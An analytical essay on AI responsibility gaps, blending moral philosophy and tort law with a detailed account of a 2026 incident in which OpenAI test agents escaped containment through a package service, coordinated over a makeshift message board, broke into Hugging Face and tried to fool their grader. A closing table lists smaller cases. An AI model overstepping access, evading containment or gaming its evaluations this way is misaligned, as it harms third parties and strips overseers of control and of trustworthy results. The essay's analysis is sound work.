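# Whether responsibility gaps widen as AI agents become more autonomous and possibly misaligned

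## What autonomy, misalignment and a responsibility gap are

A responsibility gap occurs when a harm seems to call for someone to answer for it, but nobody meets the conditions for being blamed. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* brought the term into the debate about machines in 2004, using examples that included lifts, a robot dog and a Mars vehicle. The debate now concerns AI agents, which can work for hours on other people's computer systems and sometimes do what their developers forbade. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whether such conduct leaves more harm that nobody is to blame for, or that nobody has to pay for, depends partly on facts and partly on the meaning of a few terms that engineers, philosophers and lawyers use differently.

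### What makes an agent autonomous

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other computer systems. A chatbot asked about flights returns text, while an agent can search the airlines' sites, fill in the forms and pay. Ordinary software around the model, called scaffolding, connects it to browsers, code and databases, as the think tank Interface explained in *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025). The company that trains the model is its developer, and whoever puts an agent to work is its deployer, so a developer that tests its own model is both.

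Autonomy is how much an agent does, for how long and with what powers, without a person approving each step. Duration, powers and approval vary separately. An agent confined to a copy of one spreadsheet can do little harm in eight hours, while one with an administrator's password and an open internet connection can do a lot of harm in a minute. A person may confirm every command, only read a summary at the end, or do something in between.

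Task length is usually measured by the time a person would need to do the same task. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its coding agents completed, on their own, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, 2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share was 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the company's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen, which leaves little time for a person to approve each step.

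A deployer who wants reliable work has to assign much shorter tasks. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated from OpenAI's data that its agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he allowed for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. On the best-known benchmark, run by the evaluation organization METR, the equivalent figure for a leading model of early 2026 is about four hours. Benchmark tasks, unlike much office work, tend to have answers that a computer can check.

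Legal writers sometimes mean something else by autonomy. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, calls a system autonomous if its developers and deployers do not fully determine its behaviour in advance. A spam filter that learns its rules from examples of junk mail is autonomous in this sense, although it can only sort messages. The two senses call for different remedies. A deployer can quickly shorten an agent's tasks or take away its passwords, but nobody yet knows how to make a large neural network's behaviour fully predictable.

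### Mistakes, unintended means and unintended goals

A system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. An example helps distinguish misalignment from ordinary error. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its data storage costs but forbids it to delete customer records, and the developer trained the agent to obey such prohibitions.

The agent makes a plain mistake if it misreads a folder's label and deletes customer records, thinking they are old test files. It was pursuing the assigned goal but got a fact wrong, as a human clerk might.

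An agent uses unintended means to pursue the goal the company set if it correctly identifies the records to delete, is blocked from deleting them, and then deletes them using an administrator's password it finds in a stray file.

An unintended goal is a goal that the system acquired in training but nobody assigned to it. The agent would be acting on such a goal if it used the password to rent servers and keep a copy of itself running there, which would not lower the storage bill.

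The term "misalignment" has no settled meaning. Interface uses "misalignment with user intentions" for cases where an agent fails to interpret its instructions correctly, which includes many ordinary mistakes.

Real cases are harder to sort than invented ones. If an agent stole a password, the log would look the same whether the agent was saving money or keeping itself in operation, so investigators have to infer the purpose. The underlying problem, as Matthias described it, is that a neural network contains no list of what it has learned, and engineers can only feed it test inputs and observe the outputs. Engineers have since found partial ways of looking inside networks, and they can read the working notes that many agents write, but neither is fully reliable. Matthias added that people are in much the same position with one another, which is why they use examinations and psychological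 tests. Courts often infer a defendant's purpose from conduct, but they have long experience of human motives and very little experience of agents.

The classification may still matter a good deal in court. If the agent made a plain mistake, the argument is likely to be about ordinary care, and Interface asks whether the user should have written a clearer instruction or the developer should have built an agent that copes with unclear ones. If the agent used unintended means, the prohibition it broke is evidence that whoever wrote it had thought of the conduct. An unintended goal may lead to harm unrelated to the task, and a developer can then argue more forcefully that nobody could have guarded against it. Some laws also depend on what a person intended or knew, and quite possibly nobody intended the deletion. But where liability does not require fault, a victim may never need to show what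 the agent was pursuing.

### Blame and liability

In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish several meanings of "responsible" using the example of a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison. If a fly gets into her eye and she stumbles and drops the tube, she is causally responsible for her colleagues' deaths, but nobody would condemn her. If she drops it on purpose, she is morally responsible: she is a fitting target for anger or punishment, even if she receives neither. She also has job responsibilities, such as checking the tube for cracks.

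The responsibility gap concerns moral responsibility. The claim is that after some harms no person is a fitting target for blame, even though people build and start AI systems, and so are part of the cause of what follows, and developers plainly have duties. Lauwaert and Oimann hold that the machine cannot be blamed instead, because blame makes sense only towards something that others' reactions can affect, mentally or physically, and present AI systems cannot be affected in this way.

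Two more familiar problems resemble a responsibility gap, but in both of them someone is to blame. In the first, the culprit exists but can't be found, as when someone steps in chewing gum. In the second, which philosophers call the problem of many hands, many people are at fault and it is very hard to say how much of the blame belongs to each. For example, when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, investigators found that a crewman had left doors open, that nobody had checked them and that the ship was badly designed. Better records would help with both problems, but not with a case where nobody was to blame in the first place.

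Legal liability is the obligation to answer in law for a harm, usually by paying for it, and a liability gap is a harm for which the law makes nobody pay. A responsibility gap can exist without a liability gap, and vice versa. An insurer may pay for a crash that no one could have prevented, so the victim is compensated although nobody is to blame. A careless deployer whose agent causes a stranger to lose a job offer may deserve blame but owe nothing, because tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs other than breaches of contract, often gives no remedy for purely financial loss.

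Sometimes nobody is to blame or liable, and few people mind. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. Matthias chose to treat moral and legal responsibility together for most of his paper, which makes his argument about the law look stronger than it is, because the law can make people pay without blaming them.

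### How the law makes someone pay

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone the defendant owed a duty of care. The claimant normally has to prove that the defendant owed them this duty, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. The outcome depends heavily on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected harm of this kind. Courts look at industry standards, research and official guidance to decide what reasonable care requires, so the standard changes as knowledge of a risk improves.

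Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. It traditionally covers abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, where the person who chose the activity pays for the harm however careful they were. The claimant still has to show that the activity caused the harm.

Under product liability, a producer is liable for harm caused by a defective product. Lawyers often call this strict liability, but the victim must still prove the defect, and in the United States, arguing that a product's design is defective can come close to arguing negligence. American law recognizes three kinds of defect: manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its intended design; design defects, where the design itself is unsafe; and inadequate warnings. Herbosch finds that the distinction between manufacturing and design defects does not fit AI neatly and argues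 that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Interface thinks the European Union's Product Liability Directive will probably apply to AI agents.

Vicarious liability makes one person answer for a wrong that another committed. The standard case is an employer who pays for what an employee did in the course of the job, even if the employer carefully chose and supervised the employee. Vicarious liability ordinarily requires a second person who has committed a wrong, so it does not readily fit a company that sends an AI agent to do its work, although the two situations look similar. The word "agent" is misleading here, because in law an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another.

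An AI system is not a legal person in the United States, Britain or the European Union. It owns no property, owes no legal duties and cannot be sued, so a victim has to bring a claim against a human being or an organization. A victim can sue OpenAI, for example, because a company is a legal person. Some scholars have proposed personhood for AI systems, but a victim who won a judgment against a system with no assets would collect nothing unless the law also required someone to fund or insure it.

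Legislators can also move liability by statute. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, as Interface describes it, the manufacturer or software developer, rather than the person in the driving seat, is criminally liable for the way a car drives itself. For civil claims, compulsory insurance pays victims promptly, and the insurer can then recover the money from the party best placed to have prevented the harm. Interface proposes a similar approach for AI agents, with five levels. The user would carry most of the liability for an agent that does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the developer would carry more as the user's control shrinks. Under that scheme, greater autonomy need not leave a gap in liability.

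### Matthias's claim

Matthias started from the widely accepted view that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what they did. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies how it will behave. An operator who runs it within that specification is responsible for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the specification. A machine that keeps learning while it works upsets this arrangement, because nobody can specify beforehand what it will do. In one of his examples, an office tower's lift system learns the building's traffic by trial and error and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. Matthias argued that because learning by trial and error necessarily involves errors, the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this one,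 even with faultless engineering. He concluded that it would be unjust to blame the makers or operators of such machines for what they could not control. Society would have to either give up the machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

Whether there is a responsibility gap depends heavily on what counts as prediction. Matthias conceded in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warning of the dangers. In another footnote, he argued that statistical knowledge does not usefully answer the question of responsibility, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best does not guarantee that a given lift will not make an error. That may be right about blame for a single incident, such as the half-hour on the 34th floor, but negligence law requires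 less. A manufacturer who knows that its lifts must make errors to learn has foreseen errors of that kind, so the remaining question is whether it took reasonable care to limit the harm they do.

Later writers have disputed both the moral and the legal side of the claim. Lauwaert and Oimann deny that autonomous systems necessarily leave a responsibility gap, or that such a gap would necessarily be a problem. Herbosch argues that tort law has handled similar uncertainty before, as in medical malpractice cases where nobody can be sure what difference the treatment made, and that AI agents require adjustments to tort law rather than a new system. Matthias's examples are milder than the conduct now at issue, because his machines make errors at their tasks but never break a prohibition to finish one.

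## The argument that autonomy and misalignment widen the gap

To cover agents that break prohibitions, Matthias's argument needs a premise about misalignment:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew, or should have known, that it might happen.
2. As an agent becomes more autonomous, people have less control over what it does.
3. As an agent becomes more misaligned, people know less about what it will do.
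4. The agent itself is not a fitting target for blame.
5. So the more autonomous and misaligned agents become, the more harm they cause for which nobody is to blame.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, even if all four premises are true. Blame requires enough control and knowledge, so losing some of either rules out blame only if the person no longer has enough. A supervisor who needs a minute to stop an agent, rather than a second, has less control but may well have enough. The argument also leaves out blame for earlier decisions, such as the decision to release the agent, which several of the objections appeal to.

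### How much knowledge and control blame requires

*Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) lists three conditions for blame: knowledge, control and moral agency, which is the ability to recognize moral reasons and act on them. A person who did not know can still meet the knowledge condition if they should have known.

Philosophers disagree about when someone should have known. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze 2022) contrasts two accounts. Michael Zimmerman holds that ignorance is culpable only if it results from an earlier act that the person knew was wrong. George Sher holds that people can be responsible without ever realizing that they were acting wrongly, if their ignorance comes from the beliefs, desires and dispositions that make them who they are. Suppose a developer's safety team never thinks to test whether its agent will use passwords it happens to find. For Zimmerman, the team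 is to blame only if this oversight resulted from something it knew was wrong, such as skipping a review. For Sher, a habitual lack of interest in such risks could be enough. Zimmerman's account leaves a wider responsibility gap because it excuses more ignorance, whether or not a machine is involved.

Vallor and Vierkant (2024) point out in *Find the Gap* that people often lack knowledge and control too. Psychologists have found that hunger, fatigue and unnoticed cues can affect people's choices, and that people often make up the reasons they give afterwards. Researchers still dispute how well some of these findings replicate. But people still hold one another responsible, and if imperfect knowledge and control ruled out blame, hardly anyone would be to blame for anything. The premise that responsibility requires knowledge and control is therefore plausible only if the amount required is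 fairly low, and a lower requirement leaves fewer harms for which no one is responsible.

### What people give up when an agent works alone

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, divides machine autonomy into independence from direct intervention, from continuous oversight and from explicit instruction. In one of her examples, a self-driving car is slow to detect a child on a street striped with shadows. It asks the passenger to take over too late for her to have any useful control, and it hits the child.

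However, people can have control without controlling each step. Van de Poel and Sand's *Responsibility beyond Control* reports Ezio Di Nucci's argument that people use autonomous technologies to gain control. A hospital whose agent checks every prescription overnight may have more control over dosing errors than one that relies on two tired pharmacists, even though nobody approves each check. The people around an agent also decide which passwords it holds, which networks it can reach and when it must stop. Vallor and Vierkant similarly argue that people move out of the loop of a particular task, but the system still depends on its developers, deployers and regulators.

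The hospital gains control only if the agent does the job the hospital gave it. If the agent starts approving prescriptions without reading them because that clears the queue faster, the hospital has lost control of its prescribing and may not notice for weeks. So misalignment threatens control as well as knowledge. The claim that autonomy reduces control is fairly weak if the agent is well aligned, but much stronger if it is misaligned.

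### Knowing the risk without predicting the act

Like the maker of Matthias's learning lifts, a developer can know that its agent is likely to misbehave without being able to predict any particular act. Suppose an agent uses a forbidden password in 2 of every 100 test runs. The developer cannot predict which run will go wrong, but it knows the approximate rate, the type of conduct and some of the damage the agent could do with the password. It knows more than a rival that never tested its own equally misaligned agent.

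Knowledge and control can therefore move in opposite directions. A developer that gives an agent longer tasks and more passwords has less control over it, but learns more about the risk with each incident. Keeping the agent in a sealed test environment gives the developer nearly complete control, though it may learn little about what the agent would do on the open internet. Because a developer that has lost some control may have gained the knowledge that makes it blameworthy, autonomy and misalignment are not simply two losses that add up, as the argument assumes.

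Hidden misalignment is the strongest support for the premise. An agent with an unintended goal might behave well in every test and act on the goal only once it had the means. Good test results would then give the developer false confidence. Goetze quotes Michael Horowitz, who asked what follows if the programmer of an autonomous weapon never imagined the situation in which it did harm. Developers who have read about hidden goals cannot say that they never imagined them, but knowing that such goals are possible is not evidence that a particular model has one.

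### Blaming the agent

Goetze argues that an autonomous system has no intentions or desires and does not respond to moral reasons, so blaming it would be as pointless as King Xerxes whipping the sea for bad weather. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks allow that a machine could have beliefs, desires and intentions, which would make it what they call a minimal agent, but they too think it would not be open to blame unless it could respond to moral reasons. Retraining an agent after an accident may prevent another one, but this is no more a form of blame than repairing a brake is.

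The premise looks sound for present agents, but it may not always be true. Porter thinks that a future system that genuinely acted for the sake of others could bear a small share of moral responsibility. Danaher (2022) notes in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that Christian List has compared some AI systems to organizations and suggested that such systems might bear a form of moral and legal responsibility.

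### Blame for releasing the agent

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is to blame for the crash because he chose to drive. Philosophers call this reasoning tracing, because it traces blame from a moment when the person lacked control back to an earlier one when he had it. By the same reasoning, a company that releases an agent it knows is unpredictable is to blame for what the agent does, because the company could have chosen not to use an unpredictable system for the job.

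Porter develops this reply in detail, separating whether a harm was someone's doing from whether they are to blame for it. In her view, unforeseen harm traces back both to the person who gave the system its task and to the people who designed and approved it. They are to blame if they were negligent. They are also to blame if they considered only the likelihood and severity of harm, not other moral values, and the purpose of using the system did not justify the risk. This standard is strict, because even careful engineers can be to blame if their product is dangerous and its use is trivial.

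Vallor and Vierkant report the usual answer, that refusing to use unpredictable systems becomes a bad policy as the systems become more useful and safer overall. If a fleet of self-driving cars halved road deaths, releasing it was probably right, and on Porter's account nobody need be to blame for the remaining deaths. Tracing blame back to the decision to release a system therefore works when the release was reckless, but not when it was justified and still caused harm.

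Tracing also runs into the problem of many hands. Goetze doubts that anyone can single out a few of the people behind a release as the cause of the harm without being arbitrary. He proposes that computing professionals have a duty to take responsibility for the harm their systems do, even when they are not to blame. This would give victims someone to turn to, though it would leave the gap in blame open. The problem of many hands is smaller if a named executive has to approve each release.

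Tracing responsibility back to the developer is convincing when the developer knew about the misalignment. If a developer saw its agent take forbidden passwords in testing and released it with nothing to stop this, victims can fairly blame the developer for that choice. Tracing is much less convincing when careful tests missed a hidden goal. In that case the developer knew only that tests can miss things, which every developer knows about every model, so blame on that basis would fall on anyone who releases a capable agent. Some people would accept this, but they would be objecting to the release of capable agents in general rather than to one developer's conduct.

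### Doubts about whether there is a gap at all

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), denies that technology creates responsibility gaps. In Danaher's summary, the argument covers two cases. If responsibility for the harm traces back to a human being, there is no gap. If it does not, and it isn't appropriate to hold the machine responsible either, then it is a mistake to demand that somebody answer for the harm, so there is still no gap.

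Part of this dispute is about what "gap" means. If the number of harmful acts for which nobody is to blame rose from 10 a year to 1,000, the conclusion of the numbered argument would be true, but Tigard could consistently maintain that there was still no gap. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021), he accepts that very often nobody deserves punishment for a technological harm, although he thinks there are often good reasons to hold people responsible anyway.

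In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci criticize writers who dismiss the gap as a false problem. They distinguish culpability from moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. If a company cannot explain why its agent wiped a clinic's records, the patients lack an explanation whether or not anyone deserves blame.

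Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. They define a gap as a case where an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but it is impossible to blame any human. They reason that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, which contradicts the second half of the definition.

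The weak point is the principle that a reason to do something implies the ability to do it. Danaher, drawing on Lisa Tessman and Bernard Williams, argues that a doctor who can save only one of two patients may still have failed in a duty to the other, and anyone who agrees will probably doubt the principle. The conclusion also rules out only cases where blame is fitting but impossible. It does not show that somebody is to blame for every harm, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept that some harms are mere accidents.

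Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suspect that people see a gap because they imagine a human being doing what the machine did. They suggest that a young child would be a better comparison. People don't blame a toddler for causing harm, but they do ask who was supposed to be watching, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks take much the same approach to machines. In their view, the problem is a lack of control. An agent has a *control gap* if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate, which they treat as equivalent to posing a morally unacceptable risk to others. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close such gaps. If they fail, they are to blame for the gap even before anything goes wrong, and indirectly to blame for any harm that follows.

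The idea of a control gap fits misaligned agents well. The agent that takes a forbidden password in 2 of 100 runs has a control gap on the day of its release, even if it never harms anyone. The idea also separates the drunk driver from a sober one who crashes because the sun was in her eyes, since the sober driver exposed others only to a risk that people accept. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks assume that any control gap in an artificial agent results from a failure by the people behind it. That is doubtful if a hidden goal makes an agent far more dangerous than any careful test could have shown. The risk was unacceptable, but the developer's ignorance may be a good excuse. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp later separated the difficulty of finding out who is to blame from the problem of misplaced control.

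In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps: What Is the Problem?* (2022), Peter Königs asked those who believe in responsibility gaps to explain when they occur and why anyone should worry about them. The objections above leave gaps in only two fairly narrow cases, when a justified release turns out badly and when careful testing misses a hidden goal. Greater autonomy alone does not produce either case, but more capable agents could make both more common, particularly if their hidden goals become harder to detect.

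Königs was not persuaded that responsibility gaps have bad consequences, or that they violate the rules of war, the concern that had led Robert Sparrow to oppose autonomous weapons. Danaher even welcomes some gaps, because letting a machine make a tragic choice, such as which patient gets the last ventilator, can spare people a terrible burden. That reason doesn't apply when an agent steals a password, since nobody faced a tragic choice. Vallor and Vierkant give a better reason to worry. After some grave harms, they argue, a corporate fine will not satisfy the victims or restore public trust if nobody is blamed. This is plausible for deaths but less so for a stolen database, where the victim may care mostly about the money.

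### What widening would mean for liability

A victim receives money only if four things happen: somebody identifies the source of the harm, the victim proves a legal wrong, the victim proves that the wrong caused the harm, and the defendant is able to pay. The victim's overall chance of payment is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened.

Suppose an agent breaks into a shop's customer database, and the probabilities are 0.9 for identification, 0.5 for a legal wrong, 0.8 for causation and 1.0 for payment. The shop's chance of being paid is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.36, so out of 100 such shops, about 36 would receive payment and 64 would fall into the liability gap. These figures are invented, as are those in the table, which changes one factor at a time.

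| Situation | Identification | Legal wrong | Causation | Payment | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| The deployer used a false name | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| Courts regard the act as unforeseeable | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| Several agents may have done the damage | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| The deployer is nearly bankrupt | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
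| Victims need not prove carelessness | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

One low factor is enough to defeat most claims, however high the others are, so reforms help most where the chance is lowest. Making identification certain would raise the starting figure only from 0.36 to 0.40, while removing the need to prove carelessness would raise it to 0.65, even if nobody was morally to blame.

The chance of each step has to be conditional on the earlier ones because the steps are connected. Perhaps only 60 per cent of all deployers could pay a large judgment, but nearly all of those that victims can identify could, because big companies keep records that help victims trace them and fly-by-night operators do not. Using 0.6 for payment would therefore give an overall chance of 0.22, which is too low.

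Autonomy could reduce several of these factors. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent arranges the mass copying of protected data. The request was too general to show that the user intended or knew of any infringement, and the developer can argue that it sold a general-purpose tool. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. The paper proposes borrowing from maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship if its owner fails to appear. A court could similarly seize the agent's funds, but this helps only if the agent has any.

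Misalignment could make a legal wrong easier or harder to prove. A record of similar misconduct in testing helps a victim show that the developer should have taken more care, whereas a goal that nobody could detect helps the developer. Hugging Face knows whose agents broke in, and OpenAI is a large company, so identifying the defendant and collecting damages are unlikely to be the main obstacles to a claim. The claim's success would depend mostly on proving a legal wrong and causation.

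Whether the gap has widened also depends on what the agent replaced. If the shop's intruder had been a contractor's employee acting in the course of the job, the contractor would probably have been liable. The figures might then be 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0, which multiply to 0.68, and 0.36 represents a much wider gap than that. If the intruder had been an anonymous human hacker, the figures might be 0.2, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.1, which multiply to less than 0.02, and the victim would be better off with an agent run by a large company.

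The number of unpaid victims can also grow while the share of victims who go unpaid shrinks. If break-ins rose from 100 to 1,000 a year and each victim's chance of being paid rose from 0.36 to 0.50, the number of unpaid victims would rise from 64 to 500.

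## What agents have done without authorization

The best-documented case of agents breaking into computer systems is the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. Two detailed accounts appeared that August. OpenAI published a technical report, and two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers examined the records of about 1,300 agents over six days at OpenAI's offices.

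### The test and the missing safeguards

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how good its models were at hacking. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The instructions prohibited all other methods and warned that they would fail.

Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. OpenAI's figure may be lower because its grader accepted any correct flag, however the agent had obtained it.

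From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95 per cent of those that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not plan to release it.

OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking because it wanted to know the most the models could do. The tests also ran without the standing instructions that tell its commercial agents to stay within bounds, and without the second model that can review risky actions before an agent takes them. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it also hadn't run the monitors it uses in many other projects to read agents' reasoning.

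The remaining safeguard was containment. The agents worked in isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, and OpenAI meant them to have no contact with one another. But they could reach an internal service for installing software packages, and that service had internet access.

OpenAI later found that its models could be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these tasks when run with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. It also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both figures may be too favorable, because OpenAI produced them itself after it knew what to look for. If they are roughly right, the company already had ways to control these agents but had not applied them to the test.

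### Two months of warnings

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used it to get onto the internet. On the same day, agents in an unrelated project used login tokens they found online to create a repository and a relay on Hugging Face. An OpenAI team noticed some of the message-board activity and forbidden internet access at about this time.

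On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaw it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.

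According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. So some employees knew about the problem, but the people best placed to keep the tests switched off did not. This makes it harder to say which individuals were at fault, but it gives much less reason to think that nobody was.

### The attack

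Agents got back onto the internet on 8 July and started a new message board the same day. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face, by Wijk and colleagues' count. They divided the work among themselves, and a few agents assigned tasks to hundreds of others.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed online. OpenAI puts the number at 14, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. By the afternoon of 11 July, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They eventually ran commands on 41 servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's computing clusters, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for systems that included its internal messaging platform. They also copied some private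 data into public datasets. In the process, they broke into an application run by a customer of another company, Modal, and used a stranger's account on a third service to store files.

The harm to Hugging Face's customers seems to have been small. According to *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently linked to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models it hosts.

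Luck may have limited the damage. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process shut the agents down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Accounts of the attack's length differ, mostly because they measure different periods. Hugging Face's engineers counted about two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI, gives the same figure. But the roughly 17,600 actions the engineers recovered span about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, according to extracts skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026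 attack on Hugging Face*. The longer period apparently includes preparations on other companies' systems.

### Who noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had broken in. It did not know whose agents they were and had already contacted law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

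On 19 July, six days after the attack ended, an alert at OpenAI flagged that agents were taking over part of the company's own research systems. Investigating staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them after its own breach, and OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident the next day.

California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report begins its account of the response with the company's own alert. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the alert was OpenAI's but the company needed information from Hugging Face to confirm the connection. A victim has to identify the source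 of an attack before it can seek payment, and here that took at least four days after the disclosure. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server itself, so it might have identified the company without help, but a small business with no security team probably could not have.

OpenAI initially said that the models had no malicious intent and had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malice on OpenAI's part. By late August, OpenAI was calling the incident a "warning shot" that should never have happened, and it conceded that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

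### What the agents were after

The agents' written reasoning often shows that they recognized Hugging Face as off limits, so the breach was not simply a mistake about where they were allowed to go. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few refused to take part for that reason, but most carried on.

The agents did make a mistake about the grader. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without solving it. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred from it that the grader would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the flag and passed. Instead, hundreds of them attacked another company, largely to learn how to fool the check they expected.

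Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the grader, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could have several motives, but the main one was understanding the grader for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions. On either interpretation, the agents were trying to pass OpenAI's test by methods it had ruled out, which makes this a case of unintended means.

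Some of the conduct fits that label less well. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of passing, so that others could learn about the grader. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early to help them. No human had told these agents to serve the group. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the four patterns behind the incident.

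There are more ordinary explanations for this apparent unintended goal. The group was trying to pass the same kind of test as each of its members. Volunteers often believed they had already spoiled their own attempts, and may have mistaken other agents' messages for instructions. OpenAI also trains its models to collaborate through an official tool, and thinks the habit of improvising other channels grew out of this training.

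At least a fifth of the agents in the sample showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records. In the cases the investigators saw, the target was the automated grader, and agents very rarely wrote about evading humans. This is modest evidence against a hidden goal, because agents with a goal of their own would likely hide it from the people who could stop them. It does not show that the agents acted in good faith, since the investigators found only three to six that even considered alerting a person and none that tried.

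This evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence about what the agents did, because written reasoning may not reveal everything that shapes an agent's behaviour. The investigators also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI set the dates under review, and the investigation's scope did not include how training had produced the behaviour.

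### Other incidents

The other cases in the table are less well documented, and OpenAI reported most of them itself.

| Case | What happened | Likely kind | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing file, May 2026 | An agent used someone else's exposed Hugging Face token to look for a file its task required | Unintended means | Whether the agent recognized that it lacked permission |
| Social media task, during training | An agent gave itself full control of its computer to set a post's timestamp, which the site's interface did not allow | Unintended means | Whether any instruction ruled this out |
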